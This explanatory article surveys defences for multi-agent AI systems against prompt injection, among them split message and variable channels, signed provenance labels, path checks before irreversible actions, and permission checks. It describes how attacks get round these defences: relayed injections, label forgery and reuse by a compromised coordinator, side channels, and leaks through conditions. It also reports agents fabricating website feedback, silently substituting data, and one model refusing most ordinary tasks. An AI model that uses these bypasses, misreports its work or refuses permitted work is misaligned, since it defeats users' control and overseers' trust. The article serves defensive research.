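The paper also proves, under one assumption, that no system of two or more agents has control-flow integrity if any of its tools returns untrusted data. The assumption is that, for any two tools an agent has, some request would make it pass the result of one to the other. An agent that reads untrusted data can then put it into an instruction to an agent below it. If there is no agent below it, it can return the data to the agent above, which can put the data into its next instruction to the same agent. The proof shows only that some requests are unsafe, so many ordinary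 ones may still be safe.

### Separate channels for instructions and data

The remedy that Peters-Gill and colleagues propose, multi-CaMeL, splits every call to another agent into a message and a set of variables. For the laptop, the coordinator's plan might look like this:

```
choice = browsing_agent(
    message="Find the best-reviewed laptop in the shop",
    variables={})
purchasing_agent(
    message="Buy one of the laptop named in 'model'",
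    variables={"model": choice})
```

The purchasing agent's planner reads only the message. Its program calls a tool named `get_variable` to fetch the value of `model` as it runs. If the review's advice to order five laptops ends up in `model`, the plan is still to buy one.

An interpreter enforces the split by refusing any call whose message depends on a tool's output. It also passes on the variables' labels, so the purchasing agent can apply its own policies to them. Because every message then comes from trusted input, the plan for the whole system is also fixed. In principle, someone could write out that plan by replacing each call to an agent with that agent's program. Branch steering is still possible, since a tool's result may determine which of two prepared messages the coordinator sends.

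To test the design, Peters-Gill and colleagues built MultiAgentDojo, which divides AgentDojo's tools among two to four agents under a coordinator. Each model faced 949 attacks in each configuration. No attack succeeded against multi-CaMeL. The other results are percentages, with tasks measured when nobody attacks:

| Model | Attacks, no CaMeL | Attacks, CaMeL in each agent | Tasks, no CaMeL | Tasks, CaMeL in each agent | Tasks, multi-CaMeL |
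| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 69.1 | 53.6 | 52.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 86.6 | 73.2 | 66.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1 | 0.5 | 78.4 | 38.1 | 24.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6 | 0.4 | 76.3 | 42.3 | 26.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1 | 0.0 | 27.8 | 13.4 | 7.2 |

On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time when each agent ran CaMeL separately. With CaMeL, about nine of 4,745 attacks succeeded, all through boundary laundering. The measured benefit of separate channels is therefore small, but the attacks came from a benchmark for single agents. An attacker who wrote injections to survive a handoff would probably succeed more often against this setup.

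The paper calls the further drop in task success with multi-CaMeL modest, which is fair for the strongest models when compared with using CaMeL in each agent. Compared with no protection, GPT-5.5's success rate fell by 20.6 percentage points. Fable 5's results are hard to interpret because it refused 52 of the 97 tasks on safety grounds even without an attack. On the other 45, its success rate fell from 91.1% to 84.4% with CaMeL in each agent, and separate channels did not lower it further.

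On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, separate channels lowered task completion by another 3.2 points on average. With multi-CaMeL, GPT-5.5 completed 79.5% of the tasks, down from 87.5% with no protection, and GPT-4.1 completed 48.2%, down from 81.2%.

Most failures occurred because the agents had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. In some AssetOpsBench runs, an agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for similar ones. The coordinator's program used this data without detecting the substitution. A shopping system could fail in the same way if the browsing agent reported on last year's model and the coordinator ordered it.

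One run that the paper presents as a success shows another limitation. The user wanted to send two people, Dora and Eve, feedback on their websites. The coordinator's planner couldn't read the sites, so it made up praise in advance, including a compliment on Dora's "clean design", and the Slack agent sent it. The injection on Dora's page failed, but the feedback she received wasn't based on her site. The system also took Dora's email address from the page and invited it to the workspace. No policies were in force, so the system would have accepted a false address too.

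### Asking the model or recording it in software

Multi-CaMeL's interpreter tracks labels itself. A simpler approach would be to have each agent write in its message where the information came from. Zhang and colleagues tested this in 840 workflows of 1 to 16 agents, with seven teams of models. The agents passed along an outsider's claim about whether an action was permitted. Each agent had to state which message it had received, whether it had seen the original source, and how many steps its version was from the source.

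Every agent filled in all these fields correctly in only 178 of the 840 workflows (21%). All 840 workflows still kept the label showing that the claim came from outside, and no agent raised the claim to trusted, so the errors were less serious for security than the 21% suggests. However, the agents lost the claim's exact lineage. For example, some reported seeing the original source when they had only received another agent's message. An investigator couldn't use such records to trace how a false claim had spread.

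Part of the problem was that the prompts gave each field's type but not its meaning. In a separate set of 840 workflows, adding clear definitions increased the number with complete lineage from 202 to 834. But in 676 of them, at least one agent still misreported either the permission the outsider had claimed or that the outsider had no authority to give it. If an outsider claims that a payment is allowed and company policy forbids it, a faithful record must include that claim and mark it as untrusted. An agent that writes "not allowed" has applied the policy correctly but misreported what the outsider claimed.

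The software that delivers the messages already has the information about which agent received what, so it can record the lineage without using a model. In a third set of workflows, models given clear definitions recorded complete lineage 69% of the time, while the software did so every time. The software also recorded complete lineage every time in later tests, which had 480 workflows for each of four models. Even with clear definitions, the models' results varied from 99% to 69% between sets, which is a good reason not to rely on them.

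A delivery record shows which messages an agent received but not which ones it used, so deciding which messages should affect a label is as hard as deciding which memories should.

### Labels signed by the tool layer

*Agentic AI Defense* (Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues, 2026) puts the record in the layer through which agents call tools, using a common standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Its example starts with an email signature whose logo has an instruction hidden in its pixels or metadata. Text filters do not detect the instruction until a tool extracts it as text. An agent then passes that text to other agents as an ordinary result.

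The defence, called decode-time provenance binding, works as follows:

1. When a tool returns a result, the layer stores the content with a trust label and a list of the earlier results it depends on. It signs this record with a secret key and gives the agent only a reference to it.
2. If the result is untrusted, the layer also marks the agent's context as untrusted.
3. When the agent sends a message to a colleague through the layer, the layer marks the colleague's context too.
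4. Before a consequential action, the layer looks up everything the action's arguments depend on. It blocks the action if a signature is wrong, a record is missing or any source is untrusted. It also blocks the action if the context contains untrusted material that nobody has cleared.

As with session labels, summarising the report doesn't remove its label. If the review is labelled untrusted, the layer stops the purchasing agent from placing the order until someone clears the review.

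However, the design labels a result untrusted only if it comes from a tool that decodes hidden or encoded content, such as text recognition for images, or is derived from such a tool's output. This excludes a tool that only reads web pages, so a developer would have to add it. Almost every message from the browsing agent would then make its recipient untrusted, which is the same problem session labels have.

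Yocam and colleagues also tested what happens if the coordinator itself is compromised. In one attack, it attaches a genuine trusted label from a harmless settings file to an action that really came from the hidden instruction. In another, it forges a trusted label and sends it to a separate system, which can check the signature but can't see the layer's records. The layer needs both signatures and its own records to stop the two attacks:

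| Version of the defence | Genuine label from another source | Forged label sent to another system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complete | Blocked | Blocked |
| Without signatures | Blocked | Succeeds |
| Without the layer's own records | Succeeds | Blocked |

In the main test, all 24 attacks succeeded without a defence, and 62.5% got past each of two text filters. The complete design stopped every attack, but so did a simpler tracker with unsigned labels, so the case for signatures depends on the forged label. The agents ran on a very small model (half a billion parameters), but ordinary software rather than the model decides which actions to block. Signing and checking a label took about 17 microseconds. Task completion rose from 67% to 100% when someone could clear legitimate content through an audited procedure.

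### Holding the final action until the whole path is known

An action can also be harmful because of how it combines with other agents' work. Checking each step separately could miss the harm when one agent reads a password file, a second rewrites its contents, and a third emails the result to a stranger.

Zhang and colleagues measured this by splitting a protected record among several agents' messages, so that no message contained all of it. A final agent then proposed sending the complete record. The software allowed 413 of 480 forbidden actions when it checked each message separately, and none when it checked all the messages together. It allowed 459 of 480 permitted actions either way.

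*SafeFlow* (Dai, Ying and colleagues, 2026) delays irreversible actions until this wider check is possible. (It is unrelated to SAFEFLOW, the earlier protocol that labels whole screenshots.) SafeFlow builds a graph that links the user's request to every subtask, message and tool call. A language model assigns the first labels, such as "credential access", and fixed rules copy them along the links. Reversible steps run immediately. Once they have run, the software looks for forbidden paths, such as one from a credential to an outside email address. It releases a delayed action only if the task requires it and the user has authorised its target.

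On four benchmarks, SafeFlow reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 69.3% to 12.7%. The agents' success rate on ordinary tasks fell from about 95% to 90.6%. Many of the attacks were harmful requests from the user rather than injections, so the figures don't directly measure how well SafeFlow would protect a shopper from an injection in a review.

When Dai and colleagues let only three of SafeFlow's seven labels pass between agents, attack success rose to 22.8%. The model that reconstructs each step found 89.2% of the harmful paths when it could see everything that came before, but 63.5% when it could see only that step. Both results suggest that the labels remain useful after they leave the agent that first received the content.

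SafeFlow doesn't provide a guarantee like CaMeL's, because it relies on a model to recognise what needs a label. If the model misses a credential or the graph lacks a link, the recorded path is incomplete and the rules can't block it. Attacks designed to hide the evidence succeeded 22.7% of the time against SafeFlow, compared with 85.9% against undefended agents. A false claim of authorisation in retrieved text raised the attack success rate from 12.7% to 15.4%.

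The standard set of labels covers sending data outside, running code and destroying data, but has no label for a purchase. A larger set of 14 labels, which reduced attack success to 8.9%, includes financial transfers, so a shopping system would need a set closer to that one. Even then, holding the order would delay any later step that needs its result, such as adding the delivery date to the calendar.

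### Where content came from and who authorised the act

Provenance records where information came from, but it doesn't determine whether anyone has authorised an action. A user may trust the shop's page to give the correct price, but the shop can't authorise a purchase on the user's card. The coordinator may also send a genuine message that contains no untrusted text, but request five laptops when the user allowed it to order only one.

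In Zhang and colleagues' system, FlowReview, a permission specifies the exact object, the operation, the destination, the agent that may act and the version of the policy that grants it. A separate model receives this policy and the proposed action, but none of the outsider's claims, and selects or rejects the action. Ordinary software then checks all five fields before the action runs. In tests of 480 workflows with each of four models, no forbidden action went through.

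The final check is useful even when the model interprets the policy correctly. In one run, a coordinator correctly reported that its action was authorised but added a full stop to the object's name. The software rejected the action because the permission didn't cover an object with that name.

In another test, Zhang and colleagues independently varied the real policy and an outsider's claim of permission. When the policy allowed the action instead of forbidding it, the share of runs in which the agents took the action rose by 88 percentage points. Adding the outsider's claim did not change that share when the policy forbade the action, and changed it by 1.6 points when the policy allowed it.

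A permission can also change after a handoff. For example, the user might cancel the laptop purchase while the purchasing agent is filling in the order form. In a test with 240 policy changes, agents that relied on the earlier policy took a forbidden action in half the cases. Agents that read the policy again carried out all 120 permitted actions and one forbidden one. Adding a check on the policy version blocked the forbidden action, but also 37 of the permitted ones. In a separate test, agents got one chance to correct an outdated proposal after the software explained the mismatch, and none produced a valid replacement.

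The check on permissions also stopped the relayed attacks described earlier. In 24 new pairs of runs with Sonnet 4.5, the agents carried out the attacker's action 21 times without the check and never with it. The user's task succeeded in 9 of 24 runs without the check and 21 of 24 with it, because the benchmark counts unwanted side effects as failures. But the software was set up in advance to block that exact action, and four of the runs with the check still ended with a security violation. A shopping system would need a rule that covers orders the developer hadn't foreseen, such as one that allows only the purchase the user has approved.

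### Messages that no trusted software carries

These mechanisms work only if trusted software carries every message. Yocam and colleagues state that their design doesn't cover an agent that passes on an instruction through a side channel. For example, the browsing agent could save its report in a shared document, and the purchasing agent could open it with an ordinary file tool. The safe default is to treat anything from an unrecorded channel as untrusted. Shared memory needs similar care. PerMIT requires several approvals before other agents can rely on a memory.

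Multi-CaMeL's proof applies only when the agents form a tree, with each agent taking instructions from one parent. It doesn't cover agents that message each other directly, share memory or keep their conversation history between calls. Keeping history is a problem because an answer from one task may contain untrusted text that the planner then reads during the next task.

There is also a gap inside the interpreter, which multi-CaMeL inherits from CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite *The LLMbda Calculus*, in which Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) show that the interpreter can miss influence that passes through a condition. Here is a small illustration:

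```
speed = "standard"
if review_says_urgent:
    speed = "express"
purchasing_agent(message="Use " + speed + " delivery", variables={})
```

If the review doesn't mention urgency, the program skips the assignment and `speed` keeps its trusted label, even though the review determined its value. This example leaks only one bit, and the planner wrote both possible messages.

Garby and colleagues build labels into a small programming language and define a stricter guarantee. It requires that changing the untrusted input can't change how likely the agent is to take any action, except by stopping the program from finishing. Multi-CaMeL doesn't meet this guarantee because it allows branch steering. An agent that buys the best-reviewed laptop without asking the user couldn't meet it either, because the reviews are supposed to influence its choice.

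Suppose the purchasing agent now deals with a sales agent that TechBarn runs. The user's software can record what the sales agent sends, but not what the sales agent read before writing the message. As with a signed memory, a signature on the message would prove only who sent it.

Yocam and colleagues' signatures don't suit this case well because they use the same secret key for signing and checking. If TechBarn had the key it needed to check the user's labels, it could also forge them. Public-key signatures would solve this, since anyone can check them but only the holder of the private key can create them. But they wouldn't stop TechBarn's agent from attaching a genuine label to the wrong content. The complete design catches that substitution by checking the layer's own records, but the user's software has no such records for TechBarn's agent.

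The user's system can still accept labels from TechBarn that add restrictions, such as a warning that a product description includes text written by customers. But it shouldn't trust anything more because of TechBarn's labels. The sales agent's reply can go into the variables channel, where it can supply a price or a delivery date but can't determine what the purchasing agent buys. Before the agent pays, the system would have to check the price against the user's limit, because TechBarn has a financial interest in the price.
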